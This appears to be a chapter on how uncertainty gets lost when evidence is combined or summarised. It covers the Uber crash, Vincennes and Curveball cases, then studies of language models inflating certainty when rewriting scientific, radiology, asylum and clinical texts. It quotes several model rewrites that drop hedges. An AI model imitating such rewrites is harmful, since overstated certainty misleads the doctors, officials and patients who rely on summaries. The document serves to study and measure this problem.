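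This is almost the reverse of double counting, since the software threw away good evidence instead of using it twice, but the effect on uncertainty was similar. Her classification was uncertain, yet at each moment the software passed on one label and one predicted path as if they were certain. It could have kept several possible labels and used her past movements to predict where she would go next if she were a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

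The operator did not learn any of this until an alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres away. When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check the danger or let the operator act, but did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. That worry was reasonable, since braking hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags is also dangerous.

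The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. Better fusion was therefore only one of several changes that might have saved the woman's life.

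The car's factory-fitted collision warning might have alerted the operator earlier, but it and the car's automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the crash with ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, and its braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 variations. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 52 metres to stop, so even a distracted operator would have had a chance to slow down considerably.

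### USS Vincennes: accurate data that the large screens left out

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a normal route, but the ship's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The ship had Aegis, a system that merges radar and other data into one picture. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), its sensor data was accurate. The captain and his main advisers followed the battle on large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, and could also show an identifying label. Real-time altitude appeared only as figures on small readouts at individual consoles.

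The "F-14" label probably came from a brief identification signal of a kind that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The airliner wasn't sending that signal. An operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield the airliner had taken off from and may have picked up another aircraft there. The signal never came back, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's civilian code, but the label stayed and the crew kept treating it as fact.

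Less than a minute before the captain fired, a crewman began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude. Three others on watch supported him, but the investigation couldn't establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. If four people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, four matching reports raise the probability that the aircraft is descending from 50% to 99.6%. If three of them are repeating what they heard over the headset, the probability rises only to 80%. The officer who passed the report to the captain had a readout in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing, and checking it would have been more useful than hearing from more of the crew.

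Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings, and the captain was already fighting Iranian gunboats. Crowe still recommended looking for a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that commanders wouldn't have to look back and forth between displays for vital information. Both men were judging their own side, and the investigators didn't have the airliner's flight recorder.

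### Iraq's mobile laboratories: a hundred reports from one man

Before the US invaded Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Most of the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency saw its role as passing on information and didn't check whether he was telling the truth.

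In December 2000, an American report said that a single source had suggested Iraq was producing biological agents, and that this was unconfirmed. In October 2002, a national intelligence estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and it attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three human sources besides the first had reported on the subject, but each had provided only one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of the three a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report. Another retracted his story a year after the estimate.

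The CIA declared Curveball's reports fabricated in May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, found no evidence of mobile laboratories. It concluded that two suspicious trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

A hundred reports can mislead if they all come from one source. To use invented figures, suppose each report is only 1.1 times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they don't. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds that the laboratories exist by about 13,800. But suppose they all come from one man, and there is a 20% chance that he would tell this story if there were no laboratories. Then his whole testimony can multiply the odds by at most 5, however often he repeats it, which would raise an even chance to at most 83%. Further reports from him can strengthen the evidence only if they contain details that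 someone can check elsewhere.

Analysts did have such details, and these were their best argument for believing him. One pointed out that his descriptions were precise and technically sound, and that other intelligence confirmed parts of them. A CIA officer who doubted him answered that the confirmation proved only that he had been to the place. A man who has worked at a factory can describe its gates correctly whether or not anyone there makes weapons, so his accuracy about the gates is weak evidence that they do.

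After the invasion, the evidence became circular. The CIA pointed to the captured trailers as a sign that Iraq had been hiding a weapons program, and when Curveball saw photographs of them, he identified parts like those he had described. The trailers seemed to support his story, but the CIA believed they were laboratories in large part because of that story.

A simple test for this kind of dependence is to remove one source at a time and recalculate the answer. The test works for human sources as well as sensors, and software can run it in seconds if each report is labeled with its original source. One CIA official who had weighed the doubts about Curveball later said that, without him, the case rested on one other human source, "but not much more." The division chief had heard a foreign officer call Curveball a possible fabricator, but hadn't thought the warning important because he assumed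 there was plenty of other evidence.

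## What language models do to caveats when they summarise

A language model can drop a word like "unconfirmed" in a single rewrite, whereas it took many people nearly two years to turn an unconfirmed claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories into a confident one.

Belem and colleagues reported rates of up to 75% for certainty distortion, meaning changes in how sure a text sounds after it is rewritten. The 75% figure comes from the worst model on the worst task. Most of the changes it counts are slight, the rates for medical text are much lower, and some models made claims sound less certain rather than more. How much a hospital or an intelligence office should worry depends on these details.

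### Measuring how sure a sentence sounds

The study used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they contained hedges. Hedges are less common in ordinary X-ray reports, so this sample gives a model more chances to make mistakes than a typical file would.

Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The researchers kept the instructions short to see roughly what everyday users would get.

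That produced about 12,000 pairs of sentences. Belem and colleagues had another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, judge which sentence in each pair sounded more certain. It received the original and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, without being told which was which, and picked one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers pointed in opposite directions, the researchers counted a tie, and if they differed only in strength, the researchers kept the weaker one.

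In symbols, let c(x) be the expressed certainty of a text, from 0 to 1. The change in a rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

and a model's distortion rate is the share of its rewrites in which δ isn't zero. The rate is the sum of inflation (δ above zero, so the rewrite sounds surer) and deflation (δ below zero).

People, the obvious standard for such a judge, don't agree with each other very well. When the researchers had 129 American graduates compare pairs from a set of 240, the graduates' agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. So the judge predicts what readers in general will think better than one extra reader would, though neither predicts it very well.

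The researchers also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentence pairs whose answers they knew. It caught 99 of 100 sentences they had made less certain and 91 of 100 they had made more certain. But it also found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs they had written to be equally certain. False positives could therefore account for most of a 12% or 13% distortion rate, but not most of a 60% or 70% rate.

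### What five models did

The first four numeric columns show the distortion rate for each task. The last two show how many times a model inflated for each time it deflated.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, for patients | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
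| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Some of the changes are easy to miss. One scientific finding was that the influence of peers and of a medical specialty's culture "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions. Claude dropped the hedge and wrote that both heavily influence the decisions. One X-ray report described a heart shadow that "appears top normal in size", meaning near the upper limit of normal. The paraphrase was "The heart is a normal size."

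Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated on both scientific text and X-ray sentences. Gpt-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced on scientific text. On X-ray sentences, gpt-5.4-nano inflated three times as often as it deflated, while Llama mostly deflated.

Whether Llama is an exception may depend on the judge. When the researchers scored the X-ray paraphrases with an older classifier, Llama inflated 11.8% of them and deflated 1.2%. That classifier matches human opinion less well than gpt-5.4-mini does, so this result isn't conclusive, but a hospital probably shouldn't choose Llama expecting more cautious paraphrases. The classifier also gave lower distortion rates overall for the same five models, at 29% to 42% for news and 6% to 13% for X-ray paraphrases.

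Models changed the certainty of hedged sentences most often. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano overstated the certainty of between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific findings, and understated it for between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, and a very certain one can hardly become more certain. But the two groups were the same size, so that effect alone should have produced about as much understatement as overstatement.

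Most of the changes in certainty were slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, the share of scientific findings distorted in news rewriting drops from between 44% and 75% to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it.

A small change in wording can still change a decision. Suppose the coast guard officer from the earlier example needs a 90% chance before she boards a ship. If she takes "probably" to mean 85% and "very probably" to mean 92%, she will board when the summary adds "very". The same small increase would make no difference if she took the original wording to mean 40%.

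### Rewriting a rewrite

Text often goes through a language model more than once. The analyst in the Chinese ship case used AI to produce a finding and again to turn it into a report. To test the effect of repetition, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but X-ray sentences kept drifting in later ones. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In a later version the effusions "may be present", and after that they "are present". Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share made less certain stayed flat, below 15% for every model except Llama.

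If each rewrite had inflated another 20% of the sentences that were still intact, five rewrites would have inflated 67%. The later rewrites therefore did less harm than the first, but the harm was always in the same direction. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 as the scientific ones, which gave the models more hedging to weaken or remove. The researchers suggest this as one possible cause but don't claim to have shown it.

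A system can avoid much of this by going back to the source each time. If a hospital has a summary of a patient's file and needs a shorter one, the model should start from the file.

### Larger models and longer texts

The models in the first test were mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also ran larger ones from three companies on the task with the highest distortion in each field. Subtracting inflation from the total gives the deflation rates here:

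| Model | News, inflated | News, deflated | X-ray, inflated | X-ray, deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
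| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger Claude models distorted news less often than smaller ones but did little better on X-rays. The largest GPT model distorted news about as often as the smallest, but the smallest mostly made findings sound surer, while the largest made them sound less sure twice as often as it made them sound surer. A buyer can't assume that a model leans towards overconfidence just because most do. The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2026, and the rates may be quite different for later models.

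Because most people want summaries of whole documents rather than paraphrases of single sentences, Belem and colleagues ran a second test on 500 scientific abstracts and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. In the abstracts, the five original models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences.

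Those medical figures are less reassuring than they look. Most sentences in an X-ray report are flat descriptions such as "The right lung is clear", which a model is unlikely to alter, so the average rate can be low even if the rate is high among the few hedged sentences. Reports also contain several sentences. If a report has six and each is altered independently, rates of 2% and 5% per sentence mean that about 11% and 26% of reports contain at least one altered sentence.

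The method also misses omitted sentences. For medical reports, the judge compares each sentence in the new version with the original, so it never scores a caveat whose whole sentence was dropped. In the lung scan example, the loss of "Breathing motion limits assessment" would have counted as no distortion. The researchers tested the single-sentence version of the judge against human readers, but they have not tested this one.

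### Findings that grow broader

A summary can keep a hedging word such as "suggests" and still claim too much. One medical abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the claim about safety.

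In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two experts marked a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many cases the claim covered ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

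Across all the abstracts, the models' summaries had twice the odds of a broad conclusion that the originals had. Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to contain one, but those from the Claude models and GPT-3.5 were not. Models that were new in early 2025 mostly did worse than older ones.

The tense rule probably makes these results look worse than they are. Medical journals usually use the past tense, so an abstract might report that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats. A model that writes "does not significantly increase" them has broadened the claim from the people in one trial to everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee are right about what the two sentences literally mean, but many readers would hardly notice the difference, and a doctor who did would probably not treat anyone differently because of it. Omitting the 26 weeks is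 more serious. Peters and Chin-Yee also checked only whether the broader claim went further than the source, not whether it was true.

### Telling the model to be careful

An obvious remedy is to ask for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee tried three instructions: a plain request for a summary, one that asked the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one:

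| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and DeepSeek much worse. Across the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. Nobody knows why, though Peters and Chin-Yee guess that it works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

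Belem and colleagues got a milder result with a more specific instruction. They told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions left the lean towards overconfidence in place, but the third removed it, so the models inflated and deflated certainty about equally often.

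Balancing the errors is an improvement, but it doesn't remove them. Suppose an analyst reads 100 rewritten findings, of which 20 sound too sure and 20 not sure enough. Her average impression of the field may be about right, but she can't tell which 40 findings to distrust, so the average doesn't help her if she has to act on one of them. The instruction can therefore repair calibration without restoring resolution.

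The two studies had conflicting results on another popular remedy, lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at zero than at their normal setting, and most of the increase was inflation. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so both results may be right. An office that wants to use the setting should try it on its own documents first.

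### Are people any better?

People inflate findings too, as the earlier figure of around 30% suggests. As a rough comparison, Belem and colleagues ran their judge on human-written news sentences about the same scientific findings, and it detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models.

This doesn't show that journalists are two or three times as careful. The models received one sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. A journalist may have had the whole paper, an interview with its author and an editor's input, and may not have been trying to restate that particular sentence. The choice of sentences could also favour the journalists, because the researchers kept only findings whose news version human raters had scored as a close match. That may have removed the news sentences that changed a finding the most. A controlled comparison would give people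 and models the same sentences and instructions, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

Peters and Chin-Yee have a better comparison, because the models and humans summarised the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that summarises new research for doctors. The study did not find them more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio sounds larger than the difference in percentages. If half of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, this ratio would mean that 83% of the models' summaries had one.

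The writers at *Journal Watch* are specialists writing for other specialists, so this is a demanding standard. A university press office that wants coverage would probably do worse. The study gives a hospital reason for caution about replacing an expert's digest with a model's, but it doesn't show that patients are worse off when the model's digest replaces a press release or when there was no summary before.

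### Why it happens

Shortening the text only partly explains why models drop caveats. A model that cuts words will cut some hedges, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites inflated more. But even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still inflated about half of the news versions.

The weakest of the proposed explanations is that a model strengthens claims it already endorses. The researchers asked the models how far they supported each scientific claim and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts.

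The news results fit well with the idea that models copy the habits of a genre. Claude and Gemini used openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered", much as science journalists do, while gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the paper's own "We find". Genre explains the plain paraphrases less well, because those prompts didn't ask for journalism. It also doesn't easily explain the X-ray results. Radiologists hedge by convention, so a model that had learned their habits should keep the hedges through five rewrites instead of dropping them.

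The remaining explanation is preference training, in which companies adjust a model towards answers that human raters like. Raters tend to give uncertain answers lower scores. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research that found a bias towards confident wording in models after this kind of training, but the finding concerned answers to questions, not rewrites. Peters and Chin-Yee also lean towards this explanation. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a preview when they tested it, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but a single model is weak evidence.

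Preference training may well be the main cause, but it can't affect every model the same way, because all the models in the first test had some tuning to follow instructions and two of them were balanced on scientific text. A direct test would give the same rewriting task to one model before and after its preference training, but neither study did this.

### Asylum interviews in Britain

The British government now uses a language model to summarise interviews with people who ask for asylum. The officials who decide these claims have to judge, among other things, whether a story hangs together, and a lost hedge could count against the person telling it. Suppose a woman says that soldiers came to her house "in March, I think, or maybe April". The summary gives March, and a document later shows April. An official who remembers the summary sees a contradiction, although she never committed herself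 to a month. (This case is invented, and none of the published figures measure this kind of change.)

The Home Office, the ministry that decides the claims, tried the tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

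That second result is weaker than it sounds, because technical specialists had read every summary before the officials saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The pilot therefore compared officials who had no summaries with officials who had pre-checked ones. The evaluation also doesn't give the number of decisions in the sample. In its user survey, 23% weren't fully confident in the summaries and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, but the survey had 26 replies, so 23% is about six people.

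The pilot's designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the tool simple. An official who doubted a line had to search for its source, and some officials said the missing references reduced the time they saved.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the Open Rights Group, says the tool was rolled out to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. The group is a British digital rights organisation that wants the government to suspend the tool. The start date is a little uncertain, because on 28 April the responsible minister told Parliament in a written answer that the tool was "not yet fully operational" (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

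*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, from the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. There is no public explanation for the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again. If all 56 came from the original 203, the specialists rejected about 15% of the summaries twice.

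According to the Home Office definition quoted by Illingworth, a summary failed if the specialists judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for consistency, meaning agreement with the facts in the transcript. Relevance, one of the five criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not in itself fail a summary. A specialist who noticed a glaring omission could still call the summary not useful, so Illingworth slightly overstates the problem in concluding that omissions can't cause a summary to fail. However, a summary that is accurate and useful could pass even if it omits one decisive fact.

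The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* notes that the campaigners were unclear on exactly how a summary was failed. They still call the failure rates of 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information, while in 2026 they failed them for being unhelpful or inconsistent. The tool may have got worse, or the Home Office may have changed the test. To find out which, the same specialists would have to mark both sets of summaries by one standard.

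The campaigners also object that 203 checks cover only about 0.3% of the cases. That percentage rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, since the number of summaries isn't public. For estimating the failure rate, whether the specialists picked the summaries at random matters more than the share they checked. A random sample of 203 puts the rate between about 17% and 28%, whether it comes from 2,000 summaries or 70,000. But with so few checks, hardly any claimant benefits from one, whereas in the pilot every summary was checked.

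The government responds that officials don't rely on the summaries. Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a Home Office spokesperson similarly told *WIRED* in October that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. If officials do read every transcript carefully, a bad summary should do limited harm.

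Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This doesn't quite follow, because people read faster when they already know what a text is about, and some of the saving may come from that. But a reader who already has the outline is also likely to skim whatever seems to fit it, and nobody has measured how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skimming. In interviews after the pilot, no official thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

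Reading the transcript also doesn't mean checking the summary against it, and Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials have no duty to check. Applicants could do it better than anyone, since they know what they said, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the tool, and they can't see or correct the summary. Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, but Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months, while the specialists failed 45 of just 203 summaries. Officials either rarely noticed the faults or noticed them and didn't report them.

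More detail about the pilot may not come out soon. On 8 June, the ICO, Britain's information regulator, allowed the Home Office to withhold material about the evaluation (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. The inspector of borders and immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections. An inspector with access to the transcripts could pick a few hundred at random, mark every "I think" and "maybe" relevant to the claim, and count how many appear in the summaries.

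## Summarising patient records and test reports

Researchers have counted the hedges lost in summaries of hospital records, but nobody has published such a count for asylum summaries. Hospitals use language models to draft visit notes, write up patients' stays and condense long charts. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time may know little beyond what these texts contain.

### How doubt appears in a record

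A doctor who writes "?PE" wants to check for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. "R/o PE" means much the same, since "r/o" is short for "rule out". Neither is a diagnosis, but the first becomes one if a summary drops a single character. Records also contain other kinds of doubt:

| In the record | What it means | What a bad summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia vs heart failure" | A differential diagnosis, or list of explanations still in play | "Pneumonia" |
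| "Cannot exclude small clot" | The test was too poor to settle the question | "Clot", or "no clot" |
| "Blood culture pending" | The laboratory has no result yet | Nothing, or "no infection found" |
| A penicillin allergy in one note and "no allergies" in another | One of the notes is wrong | Whichever version the model used |
| The same "?PE" in six daily notes | One opinion, copied forward | Six days of apparent agreement |

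Doctors often start today's note by copying yesterday's, so a suspicion can stay in the notes for days after a test has settled it. Copying also makes records longer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that notes grew 60% longer in a decade, which is one reason hospitals want software to summarise them.

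### One suspected clot, two summaries

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to hospital with chest pain and breathlessness. Her (invented) record grows like this:

| When | Who or what wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Emergency doctor | "?PE vs pneumonia. CT ordered." |
| Monday | Radiologist | "Degraded by motion. No large clot. Cannot exclude small clot." |
| Wednesday | Ward doctor | "Treat as PE for now with apixaban. Repeat CT done, report pending." |
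| Wednesday | Language model (discharge summary) | "Admitted with chest pain and breathlessness. Treated for pulmonary embolism with apixaban." |
| Thursday | Radiologist | "Repeat CT: no clot." |
| Eight months later | Language model (chart summary before knee surgery) | "History of pulmonary embolism. Takes apixaban." |

Everything in the discharge summary is true, because the ward doctor did treat the patient for a clot. But it omits that the treatment was only "for now" and that a scan was pending. The scan report arrived after she had gone home. The chart summary then lists the clot as a diagnosis.

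The surgeon sees two facts that seem to support each other, but the patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner, only because somebody once suspected a clot. The surgeon might postpone the operation unnecessarily, and the patient might spend years on a drug that makes bleeding more likely.

Real tools can pass on errors in the same way. Kahl and colleagues tested a chart-review tool that Epic built into its records system. The tool's input includes hospital discharge summaries, so if a model wrote one of them, the tool's own summary is based partly on that model's output.

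### Counting the lost doubt

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program extracted 9,184 findings, each with a phrase showing how sure the writer was, and sorted them into five levels: definitely absent, probable, possible, undecided, and something to check for. Three language models then rewrote each document as a handoff summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient.

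The table shows what happened to every 100 findings in the handoff summaries. The "careful" instructions were to add nothing, keep the same level of detail, and not turn hedged statements into definite ones.

| Model and instructions | Left out | Kept, same certainty | Kept, made definite | Kept, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 45 | 24 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50 | 23 | 19 | 8 |
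| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 47 | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, careful | 32 | 42 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, careful | 38 | 39 | 15 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, careful | 41 | 33 | 17 | 9 |

(The last column covers smaller shifts in certainty and some cases that the paper doesn't explain. Rounding makes one row add up to 101.)

With plain instructions, the models stated as definite about two in five of the uncertain findings they kept. The patient versions were worse. In these, Claude Haiku 4.5 left out two thirds of the findings and kept only 11 in 100 at their original level of certainty.

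The careful instructions helped, but even the best result preserved the certainty of only 63% of the findings it kept. The line about hedges may not explain all of the improvement, since the same instructions also asked for more detail.

Failing to recognise hedges isn't the models' main problem. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 500 short excerpts and definitions of the five levels, it picked the right level 78% of the time, doing best on definite negatives and worst on "possible". Du and colleagues think a model drops hedges when it also has to write briefly and fluently.

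A hospital could easily miss the problem if it relied on a standard automatic score of how similar two texts are in meaning. Every set of rewrites scored between 82% and 86%, and the careful instructions raised the score by only about two points.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of the program's extractions correct. About 35% of the findings were firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", and the paper doesn't give separate results for the hedged findings. It also doesn't explain how the program recognises a reworded hedge. If the program looks only for phrases on its list, it could count "the doctors aren't sure whether this is pneumonia" as definite, which would exaggerate the loss in the patient versions. The list itself is debatable, because the paper treats "suspicious for" as "probable" in its main text and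 as "possible" in its appendix.

These rates are also much higher than the 2% to 5% that Belem and colleagues found for whole X-ray reports, partly because Du and colleagues counted only findings that came with such phrases.

### What doctors change in the drafts

Researchers can also look for lost doubt in the hedges doctors add to AI drafts. Many clinics now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note for the doctor to correct. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with final notes in 62,811 note sections at University of California Health. In the passages they reworded, doctors added hedges in 4,803 sections where the draft had none and removed every hedge in 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" for "possibly", made 71 times.

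This suggests that the drafts were worded too confidently, but the reworded passages also became longer. Going by the study's averages, hedges per 100 words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The list of hedges also includes "if" and "or", which people add for many reasons.

The change from "likely" to "possibly" is better evidence, because it clearly lowers the certainty and the reverse change was too rare to be among the ten most common. Still, 71 changes is a small number among so many sections. A doctor might also tell a worried patient "it's likely just a virus" but prefer "possibly viral" in the note, in which case the draft would have accurately recorded what the doctor said.

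### Studies that graded facts

Most studies in which clinicians grade AI notes don't count lost doubt. They look for facts that are invented, wrong or missing.

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences. The notes also left out relevant information from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

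These percentages sound small partly because a note had about 29 sentences and a transcript had many more. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found 370 major errors, or about 0.8 per note. Some of the 18 sets of instructions in the study were much better than others, and one of the best produced two major errors in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product the study was meant to improve.

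Three later evaluations used real patients' records or visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* covers a tool that drafted nightly summaries of hospital stays and emailed them to the doctors. Kahl and colleagues tested Epic's chart summaries before putting them into use. Their test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at once.

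| Study | What doctors graded | Missing information | Wrong or invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes of their own visits | 18% of notes | Invented: 11.5%. Wrongly included: 9.3% |
| *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* | 100 summaries of hospital stays | 25% of summaries | Inaccurate: 20%. Invented: 2% |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries, in free-text comments | 46 comments | 5 comments |

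Neither these studies nor Asgari and colleagues' study had a category for a suspicion recorded as fact. If "?PE" became "PE", one grader might call it an inaccuracy, another an omission, and a third might not mark it. A few of the reported errors are similar. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, the doctor had told a patient to continue a drug under certain conditions, but the note said to take it for one month. In Kahl and colleagues' table, a heart specialist's note called a narrowed valve "severe" and the summary called it "moderate", although their discussion describes the reverse change.

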